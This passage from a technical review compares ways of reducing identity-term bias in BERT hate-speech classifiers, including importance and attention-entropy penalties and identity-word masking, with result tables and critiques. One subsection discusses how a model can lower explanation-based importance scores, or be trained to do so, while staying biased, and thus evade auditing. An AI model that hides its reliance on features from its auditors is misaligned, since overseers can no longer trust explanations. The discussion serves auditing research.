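These results cast doubt on the claim that the penalty maintains or improves hate detection. They don't contradict the finding about news articles, because overall F1 does not measure identity-term bias.

### Building the list during training

The penalty also depends on which words are on the list, and the Gab list is strange. Oh (2022) points out in *Diagnosing and Improving False Positive Bias in Hate Speech Classifier* that it counts "jew", "jews" and "jewish" separately and mixes group names with general categories such as "race". It includes no term for disabled people. These choices also affect the news test, because its articles contain the same 25 terms in equal numbers.

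Cai and colleagues found that "immigrant", which is not on the list, pushed a plain BERT model strongly towards the hateful label, while the listed words "race" and "brown" had little influence. Omissions like this matter because Attanasio and colleagues' penalised model scored below plain BERT on terms missing from its list.

To avoid a fixed list, Cai and colleagues train the model for 1,000 steps without a penalty and look for words that often occur in its false positives:

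FPP(w) = false positives containing w / all texts containing w

A high false positive proportion (FPP) does not prove that a word causes the errors. If "community" and "Muslim" appeared in exactly the same posts, the two words would have the same FPP even if the model ignored "community". The program therefore uses Sampling and Occlusion to measure the importance of the words with a high FPP, about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary, and keeps those with high scores. In the next 1,000 steps it penalises the importance of these words, but only in texts that the model gets wrong. It then removes the penalty for the last 1,000 steps.

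The resulting list had 32 words, including 12 of the original 25. It added "immigrant", "african" and "liberal", but also "nazi", "traitor" and "fucking", which are often evidence of abuse. F1 was 48.0, close to plain BERT's 48.6. Precision rose from 41 to 45 per cent and recall fell from 59 to 53 per cent, so the model raised fewer false alarms but missed more hate.

The search missed "homosexual" and "transgender", although the model relied on both. Most training posts with these words were presumably hateful, so relying on the words led to correct classifications, and the search covers only misclassified posts. The importance of both words still fell by more than half during the correction, which Cai and colleagues attribute to BERT's similar vectors for related words. When they penalised only six words, including "muslims" and "islam", the importance of "islamic" changed in step. This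 spillover can fill gaps in a list, but it can also reduce the importance of useful words that nobody meant to penalise, so they recommend keeping lists short.

Bose and colleagues update the list after every pass through the training data, using a sample of about 1,000 labelled posts from the platform where the model will run. They look for words that meet three conditions:

- The word is among the most important in a post that the model wrongly flags.
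- It is not among the most important in posts that the model rightly flags.
- It is among the 500 words that contribute most to the hateful label in the training data.

A similar search finds words that make hateful posts look harmless. The next pass penalises both kinds. For a model trained on tweets about women and immigrants, the list included "females", "africans" and "refugee", but also "kill" and "savage".

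With the updated list, average macro F1 was between 58.4 and 58.9, depending on the explanation method used to measure importance, compared with 57.3 for plain BERT. The updated list accounts for only part of this gain. With the same three methods, a fixed list of group terms scored between 57.6 and 58.8, and with the method based on attention weights and their gradients, it did as well as the updated list. The choice of explanation method seems to matter about as much as the choice of words. Scores for single dataset pairs often varied by two points or more between seeds, so differences of about one point are uncertain.

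### Asking people which words to ignore

People can also correct a model after looking at its explanations. The debugging tool *XMD* (2022) shows a user how important each word was to a prediction, and the user clicks on the words that should not count. The user can do this for a single text or for the whole task. If they choose the whole task, the word's target importance becomes zero in every text that contains it. Users can find words this way that nobody thought to put on a list, but only if they happen to see them.

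Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, use written explanations instead of a word list. Bose and colleagues note that Yao's method still needs input from human annotators. *Incorporating Human Explanations for Robust Hate Speech Detection* (2024) reports that human explanations made hate speech models more robust, but that the method required many annotations. The explanations describe the stereotype behind a hateful tweet, and harmless tweets have no such stereotype to describe. This seriously limits the method's use against identity-term bias, which mostly affects harmless text.

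### A test in Korean

Oh fine-tuned a Korean BERT model on comments about entertainment news and tested it on harmless sentences from three sources: 236 from petitions to the president's office, 236 from news articles and 214 from conversations. One version had a penalty with α = 0.1 on 26 identity terms. Another had the same penalty on 26 words with a high PMI for hate, such as the words for "husband" and "marriage". For comparison, two other versions had no penalty but were trained on 844 extra harmless sentences. The first column gives F1 on comments like those in the training data, and the others give the share of harmless sentences that the model did not flag, all in per cent.

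| Model | F1, comments | Petitions | News | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 79.5 | 57.4 | 90.7 | 59.8 |
| Penalty on identity terms | 82.0 | 65.6 | 82.2 | 69.6 |
| Penalty on high-PMI words | 81.9 | 55.7 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| Formal sentences added | 80.0 | 67.6 | 94.5 | 66.8 |
| User-written sentences added | 79.0 | 65.2 | 84.3 | 73.8 |

The penalty on identity terms reduced false positives on petitions and conversations but nearly doubled them on news, from 9 to 18 per cent, the opposite of the result on the New York Times articles. Oh suspects that the models respond to the style of a sentence as well as its words. An unlucky training run could also explain the increase, since the thesis gives one figure per model and the English models' accuracy on news varied by several points from run to run.

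Adding formal sentences was the only remedy that improved results on all three test sets, and it is simpler than the penalty. Penalising high-PMI words did no better than penalising identity terms in any column, and worse in some, so a word's association with the hateful label is not enough reason to penalise it.

### Can a model hide its bias from the explanation method?

A model can lower the importance score, and so the penalty, without becoming fair. It could shift its reliance from "Muslim" to a related word that is not on the list, such as "mosque". The importance of "Muslim" is the logit of the original text minus the logit of the text with "Muslim" replaced by a padding token, so the model could also shrink it by raising the second logit instead of lowering the first. The classification loss is not computed on the padded text, so it does not prevent this. A model that gave "Some Muslim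 students live nearby" and its padded copy the same high score would incur no penalty and still flag the sentence.

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* cites two 2020 papers, one by Slack and colleagues and one by Pruthi and colleagues, which showed that a developer can deliberately train a model to make biased predictions while giving sensitive features low importance. A drop in the importance of identity words is therefore weak evidence that a remedy has worked, especially if the researcher measures it with the same method used in training, as Kennedy and colleagues did for their word rankings. Their news test is more convincing because it counts false positives.

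The same study tested whether penalties hide bias in this way even when nobody intends them to. For each comment that mentions a race, the researchers compared the importance that an explanation method assigned to the identity term with the change in the model's prediction when they swapped the term. If the method can detect bias, the two should rise and fall together. In BERT models trained with a penalty, this relationship remained strong for occlusion and for most methods based on the size of a word's gradient. It weakened substantially for attention-based methods, especially when the penalty also used attention.

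So an auditor who uses occlusion can probably still find biased predictions in a penalised model, while one who looks at attention weights may miss them. However, no explanation method reliably identified the fairest of several models. Swapping the identity terms in a validation set and measuring the change in predictions did so more often, and usually took less computing time. The study also found that penalties can reduce several measures of bias when the researcher tunes α for fairness as well as accuracy.

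## Penalising narrow attention

The importance penalty works only on words listed by a person or an automatic search. Attanasio and colleagues proposed a penalty that needs no list because it applies to every token in every text. It acts on BERT's attention weights, which determine how much each token's new vector draws on the other tokens. In their account, a model that wrongly treats "girl" as a sign of misogyny builds the vector for "girl" mostly from that word. The penalty pushes the model to spread its attention over the whole sentence, so that a word like "adore" can count for more.

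### How the penalty works

Attention entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention. If aⱼ is the weight that a token gives to token j, its entropy is:

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ

The entropy is zero if the token attends to only one token, and reaches its maximum, log n, if it attends equally to all n tokens in the text.

Each layer of BERT-base contains twelve heads, which are separate attention mechanisms working side by side. During fine-tuning, the training program does the following:

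1. Average the attention weights over the twelve heads of a layer.
2. Apply the softmax function to the averaged weights.
3. Calculate the entropy of each token's resulting weights.
4. Average the entropy over all tokens in the text, leaving out padding.
5. Add up these averages over the twelve layers, multiply the total by a strength α, and subtract it from the classification loss.

If L_C is the classification loss and H(ℓ) the average entropy in layer ℓ, the full loss is:

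L = L_C − α Σ_ℓ H(ℓ)

Because the program subtracts the entropy, wide attention lowers the loss. Here are the values for one token in a text of four tokens, with and without step 2:

| Attention weights | Entropy without step 2 | Entropy with step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 1.36 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

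### The extra softmax

Step 2 is odd, because BERT has already applied a softmax to produce the attention weights. An average of weights that add up to one also adds up to one, so a second softmax is not needed to restore a probability distribution, which is the reason *Weigh Your Own Words* (Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2023) gives for it. The extra softmax makes the weights more even. With four tokens, it turns a weight of 0.97 into 0.47 and each weight of 0.01 into 0.18, so even extremely narrow attention gets 92 per cent of the maximum entropy.

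*Should We Attend More or Less?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2023) also includes this step in the formula. The instructions for the released code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Entropy-based Attention Regularization* (2022), are to pass BERT's already normalised attention weights to the penalty function and set α to 0.01. If that function follows the published formula, the penalty is much weaker than it looks.

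The compression gets worse in longer texts. In a text of 30 tokens, entropy ranges from 0 to 3.40 without the extra softmax, but only from 3.37 to 3.40 with it. Over twelve layers and with α = 0.01, moving from the narrowest attention to the widest lowers the loss by 0.0036 with the extra softmax and by 0.41 without it. When the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the classification loss is 0.11, about thirty times the full range of the penalty with the extra softmax. The penalty could still have an effect late in training, when the model fits the training texts so well that the classification loss is close to zero.

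With the extra softmax, the penalty also mostly discourages attending to only one token and offers little further reward for spreading attention across the whole sentence. In the 30-token text, a token that moves from attending to one token to attending equally to two gains about two thirds of the available reward, compared with a fifth without the extra softmax.

Averaging over heads can hide narrow attention too. If six heads attend only to "gay" and the other six only to "hate", every head has an entropy of zero, but their averaged attention has an entropy of 0.69.

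### Results on three datasets

Attanasio and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on English tweets labelled for misogyny, Italian tweets labelled for misogyny, and English tweets that attack a variety of groups (the multi-target set). Each training set had 4,000 to 5,100 tweets. They compared the entropy penalty with Kennedy and colleagues' importance penalty, and measured bias on template sentences, half of them hateful. The table gives averages over ten training runs, in per cent. F1 is for the hateful class on tweets from the same source as the training data.

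| Training data and method | Subgroup AUC, templates | BPSN AUC, templates | F1, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English misogyny** | | | |
| Plain BERT | 71.0 | 66.6 | 70.2 |
| Importance penalty | 78.1 | 76.6 | 60.5 |
| Importance penalty, tested terms not on list | 68.6 | 67.4 | 43.7 |
| Entropy penalty | 80.1 | 75.2 | 70.8 |
| **Italian misogyny** | | | |
| Plain BERT | 47.3 | 47.5 | 83.6 |
| Importance penalty, translated list | 45.5 | 45.9 | 81.7 |
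| Entropy penalty | 48.6 | 48.7 | 84.7 |
| **Multi-target** | | | |
| Plain BERT | 69.4 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
| Importance penalty | 56.2 | 55.6 | 86.2 |
| Entropy penalty | 74.3 | 71.3 | 91.9 |

On English misogyny detection, the two penalties improve the ranking of template sentences by similar amounts, but only the importance penalty causes a large loss of F1 on ordinary tweets. The importance penalty used Kennedy and colleagues' term list for Gab, which contains two of the twelve tested terms, "woman" and "women". Removing those two words from the list eliminated the gain in ranking.

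The size of the differences is uncertain. Attanasio and colleagues report standard deviations across ten runs of 37 per cent for the importance penalty and 13 per cent for the entropy penalty, but do not say which score these refer to. If they are percentage points of AUC, the entropy penalty's two-point lead over the importance penalty could easily be due to chance, and even its nine-point lead over plain BERT is doubtful. Their significance tests cover only the F1 scores.

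The gain may also come from longer training. Plain BERT stopped training when its loss on held-out data had not improved for five passes, whereas the models with the entropy penalty always trained for 20 passes. No plain BERT model trained for that long, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of longer training. This matters more than usual because the penalty was so weak.

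A higher AUC also does not mean that the model flagged fewer harmless texts. The paper's F1 scores on the templates allow only rough estimates of error rates, because they are averages over runs. By these estimates, the English misogyny models flagged about 56 per cent of harmless template sentences without the penalty and 57 per cent with it. The improvement was in the share of hateful sentences they caught, which rose from about 75 per cent to 86 per cent.

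The same calculation gives a worse result on the multi-target set. Plain BERT flagged about a quarter of the harmless template sentences, while the model with the entropy penalty flagged more than nine in ten. The high F1 on tweets is misleading because 88 per cent of the tweets are hateful, so a model that flagged every tweet would score about 94. Since the AUC rose, a platform could remove some of these false positives by raising the threshold, but without that change it would have far more of them than with plain BERT.

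The Italian scores are all below 50, so the models ranked hateful templates below harmless ones more often than above them. A gain of one point on such a score has no practical value. The same models reached an F1 of over 80 on Italian tweets, so the failure is specific to the templates. One possible cause is that compliments on women's looks are common in the misogynous training tweets. "Bella" and "bellissima" were among the words with the narrowest attention in plain BERT.

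### Finding suspect words

Those Italian words come from another, diagnostic use of attention entropy. Attanasio and colleagues ran plain fine-tuned BERT on its training data, averaged the entropy of each word over all its occurrences, and listed the words with the lowest values, excluding those that appear in fewer than 1 per cent of the texts.

The lists contain few descriptive identity terms. The ten words for English misogyny include "girls", but also "stupid", "shut", "trying" and several obscenities. The multi-target list consists mostly of slurs. Many of these words appear almost exclusively in hateful tweets, so it is reasonable for a model to rely on them. The diagnostic identifies words strongly associated with a label but does not show whether the association is legitimate, and Attanasio and colleagues advise against building a model on the lists alone.

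The penalty has the same limitation, since it treats "girls", "stupid" and a slur alike. This can help when a slur or obscenity appears in harmless text. The penalised model correctly passed a post by a victim of rape and harassment that plain BERT had flagged, and several tweets in which people swore at themselves or at men. But treating all words alike means any reduction in identity-term bias is a side effect of a more general change.

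### Does wider attention mean more use of context?

The method assumes that a model with wide attention relies less on single words. Since at least 2019, researchers have argued about a closely related question, whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The titles of two papers from that year, *Attention is not Explanation* and *Attention is not not Explanation*, sum up the dispute. Attanasio and colleagues cite the second to support their view that attention indicates a word's importance.

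Widening attention may not make a model rely less on identity terms. An attention weight determines how much of a token's value vector enters the average, but the effect on the prediction also depends on the vector itself. Suppose for simplicity that each value is a single number that adds to the logit. If "gay" has a weight of 0.97 and a value of 1, it adds 0.97. If attention is spread evenly across four tokens, so that "gay" has a weight of 0.25, but its value is 8, it adds 2. The entropy penalty does not restrict the values, so a model can widen its attention and rely on the word more than before. Each layer also passes a token's old vector forward through a residual connection, which bypasses attention.

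Perfectly even attention would make context harder to use, because every token would receive the same average of the sentence. To distinguish "I hate cauliflower but love immigrants" from "I love cauliflower but hate immigrants", the model has to link "hate" to the right noun.

Zayed and colleagues tested the assumption by changing the width of attention after training. They multiplied the comparisons between queries and keys by a number β before the softmax:

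Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(β QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

A β below 1 widens attention and a β above 1 narrows it. If the comparison scores for four tokens are 2, 0, 0 and 0, the largest attention weight is 0.71 with β = 1, 0.48 with β = 0.5 and more than 0.99 with β = 4.

They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on a set of sexist and non-sexist tweets, on the Wikipedia comments and on Civil Comments, with five runs each. For each model, they chose the β that gave the greatest fairness on validation data with less than a 3 per cent loss of AUC. They measured fairness by demographic parity, which is 1 minus the difference in how often the model flags template sentences before and after swapping the gender words. The table shows the percentage change in this measure relative to the untreated model, with standard deviations.

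| Model and training data | Entropy penalty | Best β | Attention scaled by β |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, tweets | −3.3 ± 2.7 | 0.5 (wider) | +1.9 ± 0.9 |
| BERT, Wikipedia | −1.5 ± 1.0 | 0.3 (wider) | +2.7 ± 0.7 |
| BERT, Civil Comments | −0.1 ± 0.5 | 0.4 (wider) | +2.3 ± 0.2 |
| RoBERTa, tweets | −0.2 ± 1.0 | 4 (narrower) | +0.9 ± 0.7 |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia | +0.3 ± 0.4 | 9 (narrower) | +2.3 ± 0.8 |
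| RoBERTa, Civil Comments | −0.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 (wider) | +0.6 ± 0.6 |

The entropy penalty did not clearly improve fairness in any of the six cases. Zayed and colleagues searched strengths up to 100, so a weak penalty probably doesn't fully explain this. Widening attention after training did make BERT fairer on all three datasets, which partly supports Attanasio and colleagues' idea, but RoBERTa was fairer with narrower attention on two of them. Zayed and colleagues suggest that the result depends on where the model's attention is already concentrated. If it is concentrated on a stereotyped word, widening it dilutes that word's influence, but if it is concentrated elsewhere, widening it can make the model attend to the stereotyped word.

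This test is limited too, because it covers only gender and a model can achieve perfect demographic parity by ignoring the text. As β approached 0, fairness rose but abuse detection got worse. For the models trained on Civil Comments, a separate measure on harmless templates did not improve, so their fairness gain came from treating toxic sentences more evenly, not harmless ones.

Research outside moderation does not support a general preference for wide attention either. In *Entropy– and Distance-Regularized Attention Improves Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Araabi, Niculae and Monz found that translation systems with plenty of training data often had sharply focused attention, while those with little data had more dispersed attention. *Regularizing the Entropy Landscape of Self-Attention* describes a penalty on excessively wide attention that improved perplexity, a measure of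 how well a model predicts text, by up to 20 per cent in models like GPT-2. In *LookSharp*, Mali and Shelhamer (2026) narrowed the attention of image classifiers and made them more robust on unfamiliar data.

The entropy penalty seems to do little harm to BERT's general abilities. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) applied it to BERT on nine language tasks, none of them moderation, and the average score rose from 77.4 to 78.8. Nearly all of the rise came from one task, and the other scores barely changed.

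### Directing attention to chosen words

Bonaldi and colleagues, two of whom were among the four researchers who proposed the entropy penalty, later called uniform attention a "strong assumption". They worked on a different task, in which GPT-2 writes replies to hate speech. Human raters tended to judge replies as more specific when the model's attention was wider (a correlation of 0.42). But they also suspected that some words deserve more attention than others, so they designed a second penalty that encourages the model to give a fixed share of its attention to chosen words. If the share is 0.6 and two of a text's ten words are chosen, the target weight is 0.3 for each chosen word and 0.05 for each of the others. The chosen words included identity terms, because a good reply has to address the group under attack.

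In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) used human annotations to determine where the model's attention should go. They fine-tuned BERT-base on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that annotators labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. The annotators also highlighted the words that justified an abusive label. A word counts as marked if at least half of the annotators who highlighted any words chose it.

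Their method, Supervised Rational Attention, takes the attention of the classification token in one head of one layer and compares it with the marks. If rᵢ is 1 for a marked token and 0 otherwise, the penalty for a text of n tokens is:

penalty = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

In a text of ten tokens with two marked, attention spread evenly across all ten gives a penalty of 0.17. The penalty is lowest, at 0.05, when each marked token has a weight of 0.5. The researchers multiplied the penalty by 10 and added it to the classification loss.

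The method has two drawbacks as a remedy for identity-term bias. Harmless posts have no marked words, so the penalty applies only to abusive ones and never shows the model what to attend to in harmless text. The marked words also often include the identity term itself. For example, annotators marked "refugees", "rabid" and "foxes" in a post that compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop.

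The training raised the proportion of the model's most-attended words that annotators had marked from 27 to 94 per cent. The effect on fairness was much smaller. The scores below are averages of the three AUC measures over identity groups, with more weight given to the groups with the lowest scores. The first three rows come from earlier research.

| Model | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|
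| BERT | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT with attention training (Mathew and colleagues, 2021) | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| BERT with masked rationale prediction (Kim, Lee and Sohn, 2022) | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues, no attention training | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.817 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues, with attention training | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.819 |

Eilertsen and colleagues emphasise a BNSP score of 0.835 in their main experiment, compared with 0.757 for the earlier BERT model. But their own model scored 0.817 without attention training, so most of the difference must come from other differences between the experiments. Attention training changed all three scores by half a point or less compared with their own baseline. On a Portuguese dataset, the subgroup score fell from 0.90 without attention training to 0.85 with the strongest version.

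These results also bear on the dispute about explanation. Deleting the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence by 0.417, slightly less than the 0.447 reported for ordinary BERT. The model attended to the words that people had marked, but it depended on them no more than ordinary BERT depended on the words it attended to. BERT-base has 144 heads, so a word can still influence the prediction in many other ways after one head is changed. Narrow attention to a word that names a group also need not produce a false positive. In one friendly post, the trained head put 99 per cent of its attention on a reclaimed slur, and the model still correctly labelled the post as harmless.

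Mathew and colleagues, who created HateXplain, had more success with attention training. It raised their BERT model's BPSN score from 0.709 to 0.745, which suggests that the model gave high scores to fewer harmless posts about identity groups. Kim, Lee and Sohn achieved the best results in the table without prescribing attention. They hid some of the annotators' marks and trained BERT to predict them from the text and the remaining marks, then fine-tuned it to classify posts.

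## Removing or masking identity words in the training text

Importance and attention penalties leave the identity term in the text and are meant to limit its influence. A simpler approach is to remove or mask the term during training, so that the model has less chance to learn from it, or none. Researchers do this in several ways, which leave different information for the model to use.

### Four ways to hide a word

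Take the harmless sentence "Two Muslim families run the bakery by the mosque", with GROUP as the placeholder:

| Operation | What the model sees in training | What it sees in use |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Two families run the bakery by the mosque | The same, or the original sentence |
| Placeholder in training and use | Two GROUP families run the bakery by the mosque | The same |
| Placeholder in training only | Two GROUP families run the bakery by the mosque | The original sentence |
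| Random dropout | Sometimes "Muslim", sometimes the placeholder | The original sentence |

Deleting an identity word can leave other words that reveal the group, such as "mosque" in a sentence about Muslims. The gap can also be a clue. "I really can't stand immigrants" becomes "I really can't stand", and a model can learn that sentences cut off this way are often hateful.

If one placeholder replaces the identity words in both training and use, the model's input shows that the text names a group, but not which one. This is the "blindness" method of Garg and colleagues, which Liu and Avci also used as a baseline. The placeholder takes on the average association of the words it replaces. In the invented dataset from the first section, 30 of 50 comments with "gay" and 7 of 60 with "black" were abusive. If no comment contains both words, 37 of the 110 comments with the placeholder are abusive,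 or 34 per cent. The placeholder then adds 1.5 to the logit, whereas "gay" had added 2.6 and "black" 0.2.

If the placeholder appears only in training, its association with abuse does no direct harm later, because real comments don't contain it. The model hasn't seen "Muslim" in fine-tuning, so it must score the word from what it learned in pretraining. It may still treat the word as a sign of abuse if fine-tuning has taught it to associate abuse with unmasked words that have similar vectors, such as "mosque".

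Dropout hides each listed word at random, with a new choice on each training pass, so the model has to classify each comment both with and without the word. Dropout does not change the word's association with abuse. If it hides half of the mentions of "gay", an average of 15 abusive and 10 harmless comments still show the word, and 60 per cent are abusive, as before.

A fifth option is to replace the word with a more general one, which keeps some of its meaning. *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* (2020) describes several rules for choosing the general word from knowledge bases and reports better performance on Wikipedia comments and tweets.

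### Masking on four platforms

*Features or Spurious Artifacts?* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2022) reports the most thorough test of deletion and masking in BERT. Ramponi and Tonelli used hate speech datasets from Reddit, Twitter (the Founta tweets without spam), Gab and Stormfront. They first removed duplicates, including 10,911 from the Founta set, because identical posts can exaggerate a word's association with hate and appear in both the training and test data.

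To decide which words to hide, they calculated each token's pointwise mutual information with the hateful label, rescaled the scores within each dataset, and averaged them over the four platforms. Averaging lowers the rank of tokens that signal hate on only one platform. Two annotators then sorted the top 200 tokens, which the researchers call lexical artifacts, into four kinds:

| | Refers to a minority group | Does not |
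|---|---|---|
| Authentic (useful evidence of hate) | Slurs, including reclaimed ones | "kill", "idiots", swear words |
| Spurious (should not predict hate) | "muslim", "woman", "gay" | "people", "streets", "yeah", word endings such as "-ing" |

The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.69 to 0.83 after they discussed their differences. The final list has 40 spurious identity tokens, most of them ordinary identity terms, but also "america", "israel" and "guy".

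Ramponi and Tonelli fine-tuned BERT-base separately on each of four platforms and tested each model on all four, using three random seeds. They either deleted the spurious tokens or replaced them with a new reserved token, only in the training and development data. Another baseline used only a third of the training posts, those on which an ordinary model's predictions fluctuated most during training. The table gives macro F1 and then the false positive rate on harmless posts containing a spurious identity token, both in per cent.

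| Training text | Gab, tested on Gab | Twitter, tested on Stormfront | Average, same platform | Average, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.3 / 31.4 | 67.7 / 40.2 | 73.6 / 17.4 | 64.0 / 23.6 |
| Identity tokens deleted | 69.8 / 21.5 | 67.0 / 21.7 | 72.0 / 13.3 | 62.6 / 17.2 |
| Identity tokens masked | 69.7 / 13.6 | 63.1 / 11.6 | 72.3 / 9.1 | 62.0 / 11.8 |
| Other spurious tokens deleted | 71.0 / 30.0 | 65.8 / 54.2 | 72.7 / 18.0 | 63.9 / 25.6 |
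| Other spurious tokens masked | 71.1 / 27.9 | 67.1 / 36.9 | 72.8 / 16.5 | 63.9 / 23.2 |
| Most ambiguous third only | 71.1 / 27.5 | 66.0 / 53.0 | 71.5 / 18.5 | 62.9 / 26.0 |

Masking the identity tokens gave the lowest false positive rate in all 16 combinations of training and test platform, and roughly halved the average rate. Deleting them also lowered the rate in most cases, but raised it when the model trained on Stormfront was tested on Reddit or Twitter. Training on the most ambiguous posts raised the average slightly. Masking the other spurious tokens had little effect on F1 or false positives, but deleting them made the Twitter models considerably less fair.

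Masking lowered macro F1 in 14 of the 16 combinations. The average loss on other platforms was under two points, but the score fell from 67.7 to 63.1 between Twitter and Stormfront. Because macro F1 averages the scores for hateful and harmless posts, that drop means the F1 for hate fell by about nine points if the score for harmless posts barely changed. In the same test, deleting identity words lowered macro F1 by less than a point and still nearly halved the false positives, so masking was not the better choice for every purpose.

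The two measures also don't show how much of the improvement came from fairer classification rather than from flagging less text overall. Ramponi and Tonelli don't report what share of the hate against these groups the models missed, or any ranking scores, so we cannot tell whether ordinary BERT with a higher threshold for flagging hate would have done as well.

The tests on other platforms were also easier than they seem, because the researchers built the token list from the training data of all four platforms and chose the training settings by average performance on all four. A developer moving to a new platform would have neither advantage. The false positive rate covers only the tokens that the researchers masked, so it doesn't show how the models treat other groups.

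### Why masking might work better than deletion

Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that masking works better than removal because the model learns to associate hate with the placeholder instead of the identity terms. If a term is removed, the model may give more weight to the words around it.

Suppose the training data contain the hateful post "All Muslims must leave by Friday" and the harmless post "All guests must leave by Friday". Deleting the identity word turns the hateful post into "All must leave by Friday". To tell the two apart, the model then has to treat "guests" as a sign of harmlessness or the remaining words as a sign of hate, and either could cause mistakes on other posts. If the identity word is masked instead, the model can use the placeholder, which never appears in a real post.

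This would explain both the lower false positive rate and the missed hate. When the model sees "All Muslims must leave by Friday", it no longer has the cue that identified the sentence as hateful.

The experiment does not test this explanation directly. A direct test could check whether deletion increased the importance of neighbouring words, or put the placeholder into the test posts as well to see whether the false positives returned. The results for the other spurious tokens offer some indirect support. In the models trained on Twitter, deleting tokens such as "people" and "country" raised the false positive rate on every test platform, as we would expect if the model had shifted its reliance to the remaining identity terms. Masking the same tokens slightly lowered the rate on all four. But the evidence is weak, because the pattern does not appear in the models trained on the other three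 platforms, and the experiment used only three seeds, with standard deviations of up to seven points.

### When other words give the group away

Other experiments suggest that hiding the identity term alone can fail to reduce bias at all. In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT-base on the Wikipedia comments after replacing about 50 identity terms with the mask token that BERT uses to hide words in pretraining. The false positive rates for "gay" and "homosexual" did not fall.

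One explanation for bias that remains after masking is that the model learns from proxies, words that often appear with an identity term and can stand in for it. In pretraining, BERT learns to predict a hidden identity word from its neighbours, and hidden neighbours from the identity word. This links them closely, so a model can learn from the neighbours what it would have learned from the identity word.

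Their remedy is to find the proxies and mask them too. It measures how closely a word w is tied to an identity term a by normalised pointwise mutual information:

nPMI(w, a) = log [ P(w, a) / (P(w) P(a)) ] / (−log P(w, a))

The nPMI is 1 if the two words always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and close to −1 if they never occur together. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 comments contain "Muslim", 20 contain "mosque" and 10 contain both. The words occur together 100 times as often as expected by chance, and their nPMI is 0.67. If 2,000 comments contain "people" and 12 of those also contain "Muslim", the nPMI for that pair is 0.03. With a threshold of 0.5, the method masks "mosque" and keeps "people". Panda and colleagues chose the threshold based on accuracy on validation data.

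Masking the proxies as well cut the false positive rates for "gay" and "homosexual" by more than 60 per cent, and accuracy improved. However, the words that most often accompany "gay" in a hostile dataset probably include insults, so masking them could hide abuse that a moderation model should detect. Accuracy can rise even if the model misses more abuse, as long as the number of harmless comments it wrongly flags falls by more.

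Steed and colleagues had already run a more drastic version of the test with RoBERTa, removing comments that mention identity terms from the fine-tuning data. This reduced bias only in models without pretraining. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, obtained the same result with BERT-base. One of their models labelled the one-word text "gay" as toxic. They suspect that a pretrained model would do this even if the word never appeared in fine-tuning, because its pretraining data included web text that used the word as an insult.

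These findings are hard to reconcile with the large gains that Ramponi and Tonelli achieved. Different measures may be part of the reason. Ramponi and Tonelli report one false positive rate for all 40 tokens together, in which common words such as "white" and "women" probably count for much more than "homosexual". Masking could therefore help on average and still fail for the groups with the worst bias. Their data also come from different platforms and have labels for hate speech instead of toxicity in general. The choice of placeholder seems less likely to explain the difference. BERT is pretrained to predict the word behind its mask token, which is not true of a newly reserved token, but when Panda and colleagues tried other placeholders, an underscore did about as well as the mask token and an out-of-vocabulary token did worse.

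Evidence from outside moderation also suggests that proxies matter. The three research groups that worked with the Wikipedia comments also trained models to predict people's occupations from online biographies. Baksi and colleagues found that balancing the number of men and women in each occupation had no effect, but deleting the 75 words whose vectors were closest to "he" and "she" brought the gap in true positive rates between men and women closer to zero. Panda and colleagues summarised this gap over all occupations as 0.145 for ordinary BERT, 0.103 with the gendered pronouns masked, and 0.088 with proxies masked too. Masking 30 per cent of all words at random lowered it to 0.110, almost as much as masking the pronouns, so some of the benefit of hiding identity words may come from making the model less dependent on any single word.

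### Random dropout

Zueva, Kabirova and Kalaidin (2020), in *Reducing Unintended Identity Bias in Russian Hate Speech Detection*, tested identity dropout on 100,000 comments from a Russian social network. During training, they replaced each word on a list of 214 with an "unknown" token half the time. Their main model was a small network with a self-attention layer, much simpler than BERT.

They also combined dropout with other remedies. One was to add 25,000 texts generated by a language model, each starting with a word from the list. They expected these texts to be harmless because the language model had been trained on news, fairy tales and classic literature. Another was to train the classifier to predict both whether a comment is abusive and which category of listed words it contains. The bias score below combines AUCs for the different groups, and a higher score means less bias.

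| Training | Bias AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Identity dropout | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Generated texts | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Dropout and generated texts | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Dropout, generated texts and category prediction | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Dropout alone barely changed the bias and lowered F1 by six points, while the generated texts improved both. This fits the arithmetic above, because new harmless examples weaken the association between word and label, while dropout leaves it in place. Adding dropout to the generated texts still improved each measure by a further two points.

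The drop in F1 may be partly due to the word list, which includes derogatory words for women and Chechens alongside "woman", "Jew" and "gay". It also includes "cow", an insult about someone's looks, and "IP", which can be part of a threat. Hiding such words removes real evidence of abuse. The tests are also weak evidence about BERT, which Zueva and colleagues expected to do better but did not try.

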